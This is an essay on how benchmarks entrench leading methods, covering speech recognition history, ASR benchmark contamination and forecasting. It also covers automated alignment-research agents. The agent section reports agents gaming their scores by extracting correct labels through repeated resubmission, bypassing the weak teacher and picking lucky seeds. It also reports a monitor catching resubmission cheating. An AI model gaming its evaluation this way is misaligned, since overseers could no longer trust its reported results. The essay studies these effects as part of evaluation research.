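By the mid-1990s, speech researchers had spent about a decade lowering the word error rate (WER) on shared tests, and most built their recognisers on hidden Markov models (HMMs). Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that trying to lower WER seems sensible but often suppresses innovation. After years of tuning, the leading method sits in a local minimum, where every small change raises the error even though a very different system might do better. Almost any sufficiently new method will score worse at first, and researchers who judge it by that score will drop it.

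### Why a new method starts behind

A longer paper under the same title, by Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996), developed the argument, and Hermansky and Morgan restated it in 2003 with a simple formula:

error = F(P)

If the error, as a function of the system's parameters, has only one minimum, a team that keeps every change that lowers the error will gradually reach it. If there are several minima, the team may settle in a poor one and can leave it only by accepting a higher error for a while.

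For example, suppose that a method's error after n years of tuning is

error = floor + (start − floor) × 0.7ⁿ

The established method started at 30% error and can never get below 10%, but it has already had ten years of tuning. The new method starts at 20% and could eventually reach 6%, so its starting error and its lowest possible error are both lower.

| Years since the new method appeared | Established method | New method |
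|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.6% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% |
| 2 | 10.3% | 12.9% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 10.1% | 9.4% |

A laboratory that had to show an improvement every year would have given up on the new method long before the fourth year.

Publication habits make this entrenchment worse. As reviewers and editors, Hermansky and Morgan had rarely seen a paper that reported a failure without also reporting a success, and they suspected that researchers were censoring themselves. When failures go unreported, other groups can't tell whether an idea failed or nobody tried it.

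The argument's weakness is that most methods with a higher error are worse, and the formula doesn't help identify the exceptions. Hermansky and Morgan concede that random mistakes in an experiment are more likely to hurt performance than improve it, so a bad result deserves some scepticism. They also acknowledge that the 1996 paper was largely about approaches its authors were proposing. Bourlard mentions cases in which raising the error, once to 130%, led to a better recogniser, but a few successes chosen by an advocate don't show how often this happens.

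### Resource Management and the case for stable tests

ARPA began sponsoring regular tests of continuous speech recognition in 1986. *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation* (Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues) reports that every participant had to take the same test within a set period, and that the test's definition stayed the same for several years. The best-known tests used Resource Management, a collection of queries about naval ships, read aloud, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words.

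HMMs suited this arrangement well. An HMM represents a speech sound as a short series of states, and the recogniser calculates how well each moment of the recording fits each state. Recognisers usually did this with a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which adds together many bell-shaped curves. GMMs are fairly easy to fit to recordings automatically, and with enough curves they can match the data as closely as anyone likes. A team could therefore keep improving its score without changing the basic design. As late as 2005, Morgan, Zhu and colleagues wrote in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* that the core acoustic operation had stayed essentially the same for decades.

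Kubala and colleagues, who designed the tests that replaced Resource Management, defended the stable definition because it allowed sustained effort and let anyone see whether systems had improved. They also credited the competition with the rapid spread of new techniques among speech researchers worldwide. This benefit is hard to separate from the problem Bourlard described, since groups that quickly adopt one another's improvements tend to end up with similar systems.

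Stable tests also met part of a demand made in 1969 by John Pierce of Bell Labs, who accused speech researchers of behaving like "mad inventors" and urged them to devise clear, simple, definitive experiments. Hermansky and Morgan accept that "the performance of the system improves" is a valid hypothesis for such an experiment, but they complain that speech researchers hardly ever tested any other.

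Researchers were already working on ways to adapt recognisers to new speakers, dialects and subjects, and to cope with different microphones, surroundings and speaking styles. Kubala and colleagues admitted that the Resource Management data supported none of this work. A method that handled unfamiliar microphones well therefore gained no advantage on the benchmark. The organisers tried to correct this when they redesigned the tests in 1993.

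The 1996 paper drew at least six replies in the same issue of *Speech Communication*. Atal, Flanagan, Furui, Hunt, Mariani, Gauvain and Lamel contributed comments, and Fred Jelinek, the former head of IBM's speech group, wrote a longer reply, *Five speculations (and a divertimento)*. He agreed that recognisers should draw on what is known about hearing and speech production, but added that "Airplanes do not flap wings but have wings nevertheless". His comparison is a good reason not to copy human hearing in every detail, but it isn't evidence against the claim that years of tuning protect the leading method.

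### Neural networks before and after 2009

Neural networks offer the best test of that claim, because they were available throughout the period. In a hybrid recogniser, a network replaces the GMM. It estimates how likely each state is, given the sound, and the recogniser converts this into the quantity that an HMM needs:

P(sound | state) is proportional to P(state | sound) / P(state)

In *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, Bourlard and Morgan report that they and others had shown that fairly simple networks could do this job. The official tests were open to such networks. *Connectionist Probability Estimators in HMM Speech Recognition* (Renals, Morgan and colleagues, 1994) evaluated a hybrid on Resource Management, and *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate* (Morgan, Ellis and colleagues) described one for DARPA's later task of transcribing broadcast news.

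In *Size matters*, Ellis and Morgan varied network size and the amount of training data on the same task, and found that increasing both together improved performance. This trend was a better reason to continue with networks than their scores at the time, and a ranking of finished systems would not have shown it.

Neural networks had more success when added to the standard recogniser, which could use their outputs as features, as in the Aurora tests. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, call such features the main practical contribution of neural networks at the time.

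The first result with a deep network, presented at a workshop in 2009, came from TIMIT, a small benchmark for recognising individual speech sounds. *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition* (Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury, 2013) reports that the network had up to eight hidden layers but was only slightly better than the best existing system. Researchers at Microsoft then found that the two systems made very different mistakes, which gave them much more reason to continue than the error rate alone would have.

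The large improvement came on Switchboard, a public benchmark of telephone conversations. Hinton and colleagues give these results for one of its test sets:

| Model of the sound | Training speech | WER |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | 309 hours | 27.4% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 309 hours | 29.4% |
| The same, with neighbouring moments of sound as input | 309 hours | 25.7% |
| Network with seven hidden layers | 309 hours | 19.6% |
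| The same, after further refinements | 309 hours | 18.5% |
| GMM system with speaker adaptation and several passes | 2,000 hours | 18.6% |

The best network made about a third fewer errors than the GMM trained on the same speech. It matched a much more elaborate GMM system trained on more than six times as much speech.

### How much of the delay was due to evaluation

The same table suggests that the testers of the 1990s judged neural networks fairly. A network with one hidden layer did worse than the GMM until it was also given neighbouring moments of sound as input, and even then it was only 1.7 points better. This network still had an advantage over earlier ones, because it distinguished thousands of states, while Ellis and Morgan's had 54 outputs. Replacing its single layer with seven, while keeping about 45 million parameters, lowered the error rate by another six points.

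Deep networks needed computers that did not exist in the 1990s. Hinton and colleagues report that graphics processors made training ten to a hundred times faster. Deng and colleagues write that even with these processors, training was too slow for the first researchers to find out which parts of their method mattered. They also credit larger training datasets and better software.

There is less evidence that training techniques held networks back. The early deep networks relied on pre-training, which sets a network's weights by having it model unlabelled sound before it learns to recognise anything. On Switchboard, pre-training improved results by less than one percentage point, and with plenty of labelled data, random starting weights of a suitable size work too. Another important change was to have the network predict separate states for the same sound in different contexts. HMM researchers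 already used such states, and a network that predicted them could beat the best GMM systems with only two hidden layers and no pre-training. Someone might have found this combination years earlier if more people had been working on networks.

Other parts of the recogniser had also been adapted to GMMs. A GMM works best with largely uncorrelated features, so researchers had spent years developing ways to produce them. Deep networks did better with less processed sound. On TIMIT, an eight-layer network given such input got 20.7% of speech sounds wrong, compared with 22.4% for a six-layer network given the usual features, though the extra layers may explain part of the difference. A network placed in a standard recogniser was therefore at a disadvantage unrelated to its potential, which is consistent with Bourlard's argument.

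Yet the years spent on HMMs also helped the networks. To train a network, researchers needed to know which state each moment of a recording belonged to, and they got these labels from a GMM recogniser. A more accurate recogniser led to a more accurate network. Researchers also kept the HMM's states and its search for the best sequence of words when they adopted networks.

Deng and colleagues give technical reasons for two other false starts. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one moment to the next, fell out of favour because they were hard to train. Early convolutional networks detected the same pattern at different times, which HMMs already handled well. Researchers abandoned them, and they became useful for speech only when others redesigned them to detect patterns at different frequencies. Hermansky and Morgan wanted people to publish failures like this, which a single design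 change could reverse.

Limited computing power and data probably account for most of the delay in adopting neural networks. Evaluation may have added some years by discouraging people from working on them, but nobody has measured this. The accounts by Hinton, Deng and their colleagues explain why networks succeeded rather than why other groups had given up on them. Once deep networks worked, the shared benchmarks made their advantage hard to dispute, though its size depended on the benchmark. Networks reduced errors by 33% on Switchboard and 23% on Google's voice input, but by only 9% on YouTube videos and 7% on broadcast news.

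### Weak-to-strong generalisation

AI safety has no benchmark with such a long history, but AI agents can now do years' worth of tuning on a method in a few days. Researchers have tried this on weak-to-strong generalisation, a problem that Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To imitate this situation, researchers use a weak model to label examples and train a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They hope that the strong model will learn the intended task without copying the weak model's mistakes.

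The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the teacher's accuracy, "student" is the strong model's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If these are 60%, 75% and 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.75. A student that only matches its teacher scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

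PGR measures only how accurate the student is, so a method that ignores the teacher and finds the right answers another way can score as well as one that learns from imperfect supervision.

### Agents that optimise the score

In April 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported giving this problem to nine agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

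This comparison exaggerates the agents' lead. They could submit predictions to the scoring server as often as they liked, so the test data also guided their search, and some of the 0.97 may reflect choices that happened to suit those data. Still, their methods involved more than lucky settings. One method, which had a PGR of 0.78, used the teacher's confidence and the strong model's own predictions to estimate when the teacher was likely to be wrong, then corrected the labels before training.

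Wen and colleagues then applied two of the methods, changing only their settings, to tasks the agents had not worked on. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, about twice the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor there.

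The label-correcting method was less successful at the scale of a commercial product. Wen and colleagues used it to train Claude Sonnet 4 and gained half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they had not drawn out the model's own opinions well enough. The trial is weak evidence against automated search in general, because they tried only one method and it was not the one with the highest score. But it does show that a high PGR on two small models does not guarantee that a method is useful.

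The agents also exploited the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student choose it without consulting the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score best.

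One exploit extracted the correct labels from the scoring server. Suppose the test has 1,000 questions and the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 percentage points. Correcting one wrong answer raises accuracy by 0.1 points and the PGR by 0.005, and changing a right answer to a wrong one lowers both by the same amounts. An agent can therefore learn the correct answer to a question by changing its answer and submitting again. Agents did this for the questions they were least sure of. The researchers detected and disqualified the exploits, but limiting submissions prevented them only when agents were allowed as few as about ten in hundreds of hours.

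Some shortcuts also worked on test questions that were meant to differ from the training data, so a separate test set does not always expose them. Wen and colleagues recommend trying each method on entirely new data sets.

The agents showed signs of the convergence Bourlard had complained about. When they all started without a suggested direction, they soon concentrated on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point kept the ideas varied and raised the final PGR. So a fixed test need not narrow the search if someone makes sure different methods get a proper trial.

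Starting points can't help a method that needs a larger model. Wen and colleagues note that reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models but might work on more capable ones. An agent that chooses methods by their scores will drop reinforcement learning, just as a speech researcher with a 1990s computer had good reason to prefer GMMs.

### Searching across several benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a broader target. Teams of five agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, each tried to reduce one of ten failures, such as deception or sycophancy, in a small model. Every method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers measured how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

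closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They combined the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores 0, while one that closes 40% on all three scores 0.4. An ordinary average would have ranked the first method higher, at 0.53.

The highest-scoring method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Methods chosen for further tests remained effective on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also tested these methods in conversations of one, three and five turns with Petri, an automated auditor designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they scored better than the untrained model for almost every combination of failure and conversation length. When agents optimised only one benchmark, their results did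 not generalise. This is good evidence that using several varied tests makes a search less likely to produce a method that suits only one of them.

The agents still tended to settle on the method that dominated the published literature. Against sycophancy, 98% of their attempts trained the model on non-sycophantic answers that it had written itself. Against power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. But on two other failures, the agents switched to a different training method when it scored better. Two other agents could submit only ideas that another model rated as novel. Their winning methods matched or beat the usual ones on the optimised score, but the Petri audits gave mixed results. There, the novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

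Chen and colleagues' comparison of the agents' methods with human ideas has the same flaw that Bourlard saw in speech research. They asked 28 experienced safety researchers for methods and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans addressed. But the researchers submitted each idea once and could not improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

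They also ran 30 searches that began from the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. This shows that the first comparison was weak evidence of an idea's potential, though it doesn't prove that the human ideas were as good, because the agents could abandon them after a fair trial.

Cheating was less of a problem than in the earlier study. Agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor checked their code before each run. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to try to score higher by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

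In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best result was 65% on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. Here the agent was optimising the Petri score, so Petri could no longer serve as an independent check.

These searches can improve only what a benchmark measures. Chen and colleagues point out that rare or unknown failures give the agents nothing to optimise. They add that some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, which would make each experiment much slower. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing automated researchers on problems that people have solved but that the models could not have learned about in training. If the records of the original work include its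 early failures, testers could also check whether an agent would have dropped the method that eventually worked.

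## Testing an existing benchmark for method bias

Researchers can test an existing benchmark for method bias by varying the test and checking whether the ranking of the methods changes. They can make the test harder or easier, replace its data with data that fit a method's assumptions, try the same methods on unfamiliar data, or change a single evaluation rule. Speech and forecasting researchers have tried all of these.

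### Varying the difficulty

1. Choose one feature that makes the task harder, such as how unpredictable the next word is, and keep everything else the same.
2. Run every method at three or more levels of difficulty, adjusting its settings at each level.
3. Plot each method's error against the difficulty. If two lines cross, the benchmark's level of difficulty decides which of the two methods wins.

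Lee and Chen did much of this with a single recogniser. As they weakened its language model over four runs, its word error rate (WER) rose from 5.1% to 69.2%. Language Log points out that the results lie almost on a straight line if one plots

ln(WER / (1 − WER)) against log₂(perplexity)

The slope is about 0.6, so each doubling of perplexity multiplied the odds of an error by e^0.6, or about 1.8.

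Lee and Chen used the same acoustic model throughout, so a low error rate on predictable newspaper sentences is weak evidence that a recogniser can tell words apart by their sound. Suppose recogniser A has error rates of 5% at a perplexity of 58 and 33% at 742, while recogniser B has 6% and 20%. A benchmark of predictable sentences would rank A first, although B is much better when context gives little help. Lee and Chen tested only one recogniser, so their experiment shows how strongly difficulty affects the score but not whether it changes a ranking.

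They also left one setting unchanged that they should have adjusted. In practice, recognisers don't simply multiply the two probabilities. They look for the words W that maximise

P(S|W) × P(W)^C

where the weight C controls how much the language model counts. Lee and Chen used C = 15 throughout, which was the best value for their two strongest language models. A recogniser with a worse language model should probably rely on it less. When they lowered C to 14 for the model that used only word frequencies, the error rate fell from 32.82% to 31.05%. That is small compared with the rise of about 28 percentage points from the strongest language model, but they had not yet finished testing lower values.

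The run without a language model is harder to interpret. In the comments on the post, the speech researcher Rogier van Dalen suspected that such a recogniser can only guess between words that sound the same, such as "do" and "due". If so, some of the 69.2% doesn't reflect the quality of the acoustic model, since a person couldn't tell those words apart by ear either.

Human listeners can serve as a second method for comparison. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the best recogniser on the Resource Management test got 3.6% of words wrong with a grammar of perplexity 60, and 17% wrong without it. A human listener got 0.1% of words wrong in the ordinary sentences, and in another study people got 2% wrong in nonsense sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive".

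Lippmann concludes that the recogniser relied heavily on context to make up for poor modelling of sounds. The machine's error rate rose by 13 percentage points, against about 2 for people. But it rose only about fivefold, while the human error rate rose about twentyfold. The human figures come from different recordings, and the lower one comes from a single listener who missed three words. People were clearly better in both conditions, but we can't tell from these numbers whether the machine or people depend more on context.

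### Building data that fit a method's assumptions

1. Write down what the method assumes about its data.
2. Build test data that satisfy the assumption, changing as little else as possible.
3. Run the unchanged method on the real data and the new data.
4. Bring the real features back one at a time, and see when the errors return.

Wegmann and Gillick (2010), in *Why has (reasonably accurate) Automatic Speech Recognition been so hard to achieve?*, did this for hidden Markov models (HMMs). Their recogniser turned speech into 100 frames per second, each consisting of 39 numbers. An HMM assumes that the frames are independent once the state behind each of them is known:

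P(x₁, …, xₙ | s₁, …, sₙ) = P(x₁|s₁) × … × P(xₙ|sₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the frames and s₁ to sₙ are their states. Vowels change slowly in real speech, so each frame resembles the one before it. The recogniser also assumed that the frames of each state follow a bell curve. Researchers had always known that both assumptions were false, but they did not know how many errors each one caused.

Wegmann and Gillick removed the dependence between frames by resampling them:

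1. They used the correct transcripts and the recogniser to assign every frame in the test recordings to a state.
2. They collected all the frames of each state, from all speakers, in an imaginary urn.
3. They went through each recording and replaced every frame with one drawn at random from the urn for the same state. They returned each frame to its urn after drawing it.
4. They ran the same recogniser on the result.

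The new version of a recording had the same words, length and order of states as the original. If the original spent four frames in one state and eight in the next, so did the new version, but its first four frames might come from four different people. The frames were still real, so they fitted the bell curve no better than before.

Wegmann and Gillick then mixed real and resampled frames. A stretch in this table is a series of frames in the same state, which lasted 3.4 frames on average:

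| Frames in each stretch | WER |
|---|---|
| All real | 17.7% |
| First frame real, the others resampled | 5.7% |
| All resampled | 0.6% |
| First real frame, repeated | 23.8% |
| First resampled frame, repeated | 4.4% |

Making the frames independent removed nearly all the errors. Restoring only the first real frame of each stretch raised the error rate from 0.6% to 5.7%, even though these were fewer than a third of all frames. These frames were more than three positions apart on average, so the harmful dependence extends beyond immediate neighbours.

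The bell-curve assumption mattered much less. If it held, the recogniser's scores for the frames of a state would have a variance of 19.5, but the median variance in real speech was 54.9. The resampled frames departed from the bell curve just as much, and the recogniser still made hardly any errors on them.

Leaderboards had recorded the error rates of successive HMM systems without showing which assumption caused the remaining errors. Wegmann and Gillick criticised building a more elaborate model and judging it by WER without first checking how real speech departs from the old model.

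Their work also helps explain the large weight on the language model in Lee and Chen's experiment. When the HMM generated the speech artificially, so that the acoustic model was exactly right, the error rate was 2.0% with a weight of 16 and 0.2% with a weight of 1. In real speech, an HMM treats similar successive frames as separate evidence, which makes it overconfident. A high weight on the language model partly compensates for this.

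The error rate of 0.6% is not a realistic target for a better model, because no model can recover information that the real frames don't contain. Neighbouring real frames mostly repeat the same evidence about the state, while each independent frame adds new evidence. When Wegmann and Gillick replaced the repeated first frame with a full set of frames, errors fell by 86% for resampled speech but only 26% for real speech. Mixing speakers may also have made the task easier, since the error rate was 2.0% when each urn held frames from only one speaker. However, those urns were small and the resampled frames were not fully independent.

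The experiment also did not include a rival method, so it found a weakness in HMMs but could not show that a different kind of model would do better. It did not show that HMMs had reached their limit either, since larger and more sophisticated HMMs brought the error rate on this task below 6%.

Parthasarathi, Chang and colleagues, in *The Blame Game in Meeting Room ASR*, extended the method to recordings of real meetings, made with close and distant microphones at the same time. They drew larger and larger pieces of speech from the urns, which preserved more of the natural dependence:

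| Test data | Close microphone | Distant microphone | Trained on close, tested on distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the model | 1.4% | 1.8% | 43.0% |
| Resampled frames | 1.9% | 3.4% | 59.9% |
| Resampled states | 9.6% | 23.2% | 75.8% |
| Resampled words | 37.6% | 63.5% | 80.6% |
| Real recordings | 44.7% | 71.4% | 84.7% |

When the training and test microphones matched, dependence between frames again caused most of the errors. When they differed, the recogniser failed even on data with no such dependence, because the features (the numbers that describe each frame) changed with the microphone. Adapting the recogniser to the new microphone reduced the error on generated data from 43.0% to 15.4%, which is still far above 1.4%.

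Better features would therefore have looked hardly worth pursuing on a benchmark with matched microphones, but about as important as better models on one with mismatched microphones.

Minder and colleagues used a similar idea. They added unrelated text to the training data of models with planted flaws and found that the traces of narrow training faded.

### Moving the methods to unfamiliar data

1. Collect data for the same task that nobody could have used to train or tune the methods.
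2. Run the same systems on them without further tuning.
3. Find out how hard the new data are by some independent means, such as testing people.
4. Compare the rankings as well as the scores, since every method may do worse on harder data.

Lippmann compared people with machines on six collections of speech. These are some of the error rates:

| Test | Best machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.72% | 0.009% |
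| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Resource Management | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news, close microphone | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| Telephone conversations | 43% | 4% |
| Finding keywords in telephone conversations | 31.1% missed | 7.4% missed |

The human results are a useful measure of difficulty. The cheap microphone doubled the human error rate, but only to 0.8%, while the machine's error rate rose by more than 17 percentage points. The words were still easy for people to make out, so most of the machine's increase came from its own weaknesses.

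The two business news rows come from the same recogniser, but each of the other rows uses a different one, chosen because it did best on that test. Lippmann warns that recognisers tuned for one collection generally get worse on others, so any single recogniser would probably have scored worse across the table. The human scores also sometimes overstate how well people do, because some experimenters let people listen repeatedly, corrected their spelling or took a majority vote.

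Another experiment that Lippmann describes changed only the style of speaking. People held spontaneous telephone conversations and later read the transcripts aloud. A recogniser got 52.6% of words wrong in the conversations and 28.8% in the readings. A benchmark of read speech would have missed nearly half of the errors the recogniser made in conversation.

Systems with equal scores on one benchmark can also perform very differently on other data. LibriSpeech, a widely used benchmark, consists of about 1,000 hours of audiobook recordings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) introduced Whisper, a recogniser that was not trained specifically for LibriSpeech, and compared it with a model that was. The comparison model was chosen to have almost the same score as Whisper on LibriSpeech's clean recordings. On other data sets, Whisper made 55.2% fewer errors on average.

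The smallest version of Whisper got 6.7% of words wrong on LibriSpeech but roughly matched the best LibriSpeech-trained model on other data sets. This is strong evidence that a LibriSpeech ranking can mislead someone who needs a general recogniser. It is weaker evidence about the models' designs, because their training data was also very different.

### Speech systems fitted to public tests

The text of a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data by accident. LibriSpeech's audiobooks are readings of books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library that many language models are also trained on. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) found the text of 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 development and test recordings in the Pile, a popular collection of training text.

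Tseng and colleagues first looked for an effect in published models trained on the Pile. These models gave the leaked sentences slightly higher probabilities than the others. But simple language models that had seen neither group showed the same difference, so the leaked sentences were just more predictable. The researchers therefore trained pairs of language models from scratch, adding books with test sentences to the training data of one model in each pair. The contaminated models consistently gave the leaked sentences higher probabilities.

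The effect on recognition was much smaller. Using a contaminated language model lowered the error rate on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings from 3.94% to 3.50% for leaked sentences. It fell almost as much for sentences that had not leaked, from 3.96% to 3.61%. The study confirms that leaked text affects a model, but gives little reason to think it has changed the ranking of speech recognisers.

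*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) found a more serious problem by looking for cases where the official answer is wrong. It tested 11 open models on VoxPopuli, a benchmark of European Parliament speeches whose transcripts contain many mistakes. A model that transcribes the audio accurately should rarely reproduce those mistakes.

To find the mistakes, Lebryk and colleagues looked for words on which four recognisers agreed with each other but not with the official transcript. They found 1,113 probable errors, affecting about 3% of the words. In a subset that people had also checked, 93% of the corrections matched the human ones.

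The six models with the best VoxPopuli scores, between 5.4% and 5.8% WER, reproduced 18% to 30% of the errors in the official transcripts. No model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced over 10%. This could affect the ranking. If about 3% of the official words are wrong, a model that reproduces 30% of the errors instead of 10% lowers its WER by about 0.6 points, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two groups.

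The models' output also depended on how the benchmark audio sounded. In one recording, a speaker begins by saying "Thank you, Mr President", but the official transcript omits these words. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird show in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* that six of the 11 models omitted them too. Only one model did so when the same sentence was spoken in a synthetic copy of another parliamentary speaker's voice, made from a recording that postdated all the models' training, and none did when it was spoken in a generic synthetic voice.

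Lebryk and colleagues also silenced numbers in the recordings. On LibriSpeech, the models that most often produced the missing number did so about 40% of the time, and several models did so less often on new recordings. A model can sometimes predict a number from the rest of the sentence, so the comparison with new recordings is better evidence than the 40% figure alone.

In another experiment, they added eight seconds of ordinary conversation to the end of VoxPopuli recordings. Five of the six highest-scoring models then reproduced far fewer of the mistakes in the official transcripts. Adding another VoxPopuli recording had no such effect. These models could evidently transcribe the words correctly, but did so less often when the recording resembled the benchmark.

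Four of the five models that reproduced few mistakes were also the recognisers used to find those mistakes, which could have made these models look better. Lebryk and colleagues reduced this risk by scoring each of the four only on mistakes that the other three had found, and the human corrections gave similar results.

The cause of the behaviour is still unclear. About 40% of the speakers in the public version's test set also appear in its training set, but the models reproduced no more mistakes for those speakers than for the others. Developers may have selected models by their VoxPopuli scores, or the models may have memorised recordings.

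*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports that most of the models it examined showed signs of benchmark fitting on at least one such test. It treats matching a benchmark's spelling, such as its choice of "Mr" or "Mister", as less serious than producing words that are not in the audio. The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognisers, now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab with results for both reproduced mistakes and spelling.

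### Changing one choice at a time

1. List the choices the benchmark's designers made, such as the tasks, the score, the way they average results, and the access rules.
2. Keep the methods and the data fixed, change one choice, and rank the methods again.
3. Restore that choice before changing the next.
4. Check whether anything else changed at the same time.

In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) applied this procedure to forecasting at their own company, an online marketplace for technical repair work. They compared up to 25 methods for predicting monthly sales. The company's existing method takes sales from the same month a year earlier and adjusts them for recent growth.

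| Existing method | Forecasting total sales | Forecasting each customer's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Methods significantly better | 0 | 19 |
| Rank with the same 19 methods and dates | 2nd | 17th |

The two original comparisons also differed in their methods, dates and error measure, so Islam and Mohammed repeated them using the same methods and dates for both (last row). Ranking the total by the error measure used for customers moved the existing method from second to first, so the measure didn't explain the reversal either.

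The cause was that total sales were smoother than sales to individual customers. In a typical month, total sales moved by 7% of their average level, compared with 32% for the median customer. When Islam and Mohammed divided the customers into five groups by size, the existing method fell from second to 14th of 19 on one error measure. With 625 groups, it ranked 16th.

The significance test also had less statistical power for total sales (126 forecast errors, compared with 66,068 for individual customers), so finding no significantly better method for the total is weak evidence that all the methods are equally good.

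Islam and Mohammed repeated the comparison on public sales data from Walmart, using seven simple methods. Their version of the existing method came first for total sales and last for individual products. When they added five large pretrained forecasting models, one of these, FlowState, was best for total sales, while a simple smoothing method was best for individual products. On Australian tourism data, where individual series are much smoother, the existing method again came first for the total and last for individual series, but only one of the other six methods was significantly better there.

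Anyone who finds a reversal should first check the calculation for mistakes. In their first analysis, Islam and Mohammed found that the company's rule for choosing a method for each customer was substantially worse than always using the existing method. But they had divided the rule's errors by a smaller quantity than the one they used for the other methods. After correcting this, they found that the rule achieved 55% of the improvement possible with perfect hindsight.

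Changing one choice at a time can miss effects that appear only when two choices change together. Nießl and colleagues avoided this by testing all 288 combinations of their options, and the study that paired five sets of safety prompts with five scorers did the same on a smaller scale. A changed ranking also doesn't show which choice is right, since that can depend on how the results will be used. For example, a finance department that plans around total sales has good reason to use the method that predicts the total best.

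### Comparing a benchmark with other benchmarks

The checks so far examine a benchmark by itself, but social scientists also examine how a test relates to others. They look for convergent validity, which means that tests of the same property give similar results, and discriminant validity, which means that tests of different properties agree less closely. For example, a new anxiety test should rank people much as established anxiety tests do, and should not mainly rank them by vocabulary.

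Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 56 AI benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the property each was supposed to measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the model rankings for every pair of benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too similar and four whose results depended heavily on the answer format.

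Rankings from different safety benchmarks for the same property often agreed only weakly, and some disagreed. The benchmarks aren't necessarily bad, because a label such as "bias" may cover several unrelated problems. Benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning had the opposite problem, because knowledge benchmarks agreed with reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as two reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other.

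Desai and colleagues compared the benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, and found that a shared scoring format was a better predictor of similar model rankings than a shared property. With three formats (multiple choice, written answers compared with a fixed solution, and written answers scored by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for property. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with and without a language model as judge, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared property no longer helped predict the rankings.

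They also checked whether individual benchmarks belonged with a different property:

relabelling score = average |ρ| with benchmarks of the other property − average |ρ| with benchmarks of its own property

Here |ρ| is the size of the correlation, ignoring its sign. A positive score means the benchmark is more closely related to the other property. OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, scored between −0.62 and −0.52 against reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, so its label fits well. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, scored 0.15 against reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

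These correlations come from finished models that differ in many ways, and Desai and colleagues did not control for general ability. The correlations are a good reason to suspect that BBQ's accuracy favours methods that improve reasoning, but proving it requires applying different methods to the same model.

### Applying the tests to BBQ

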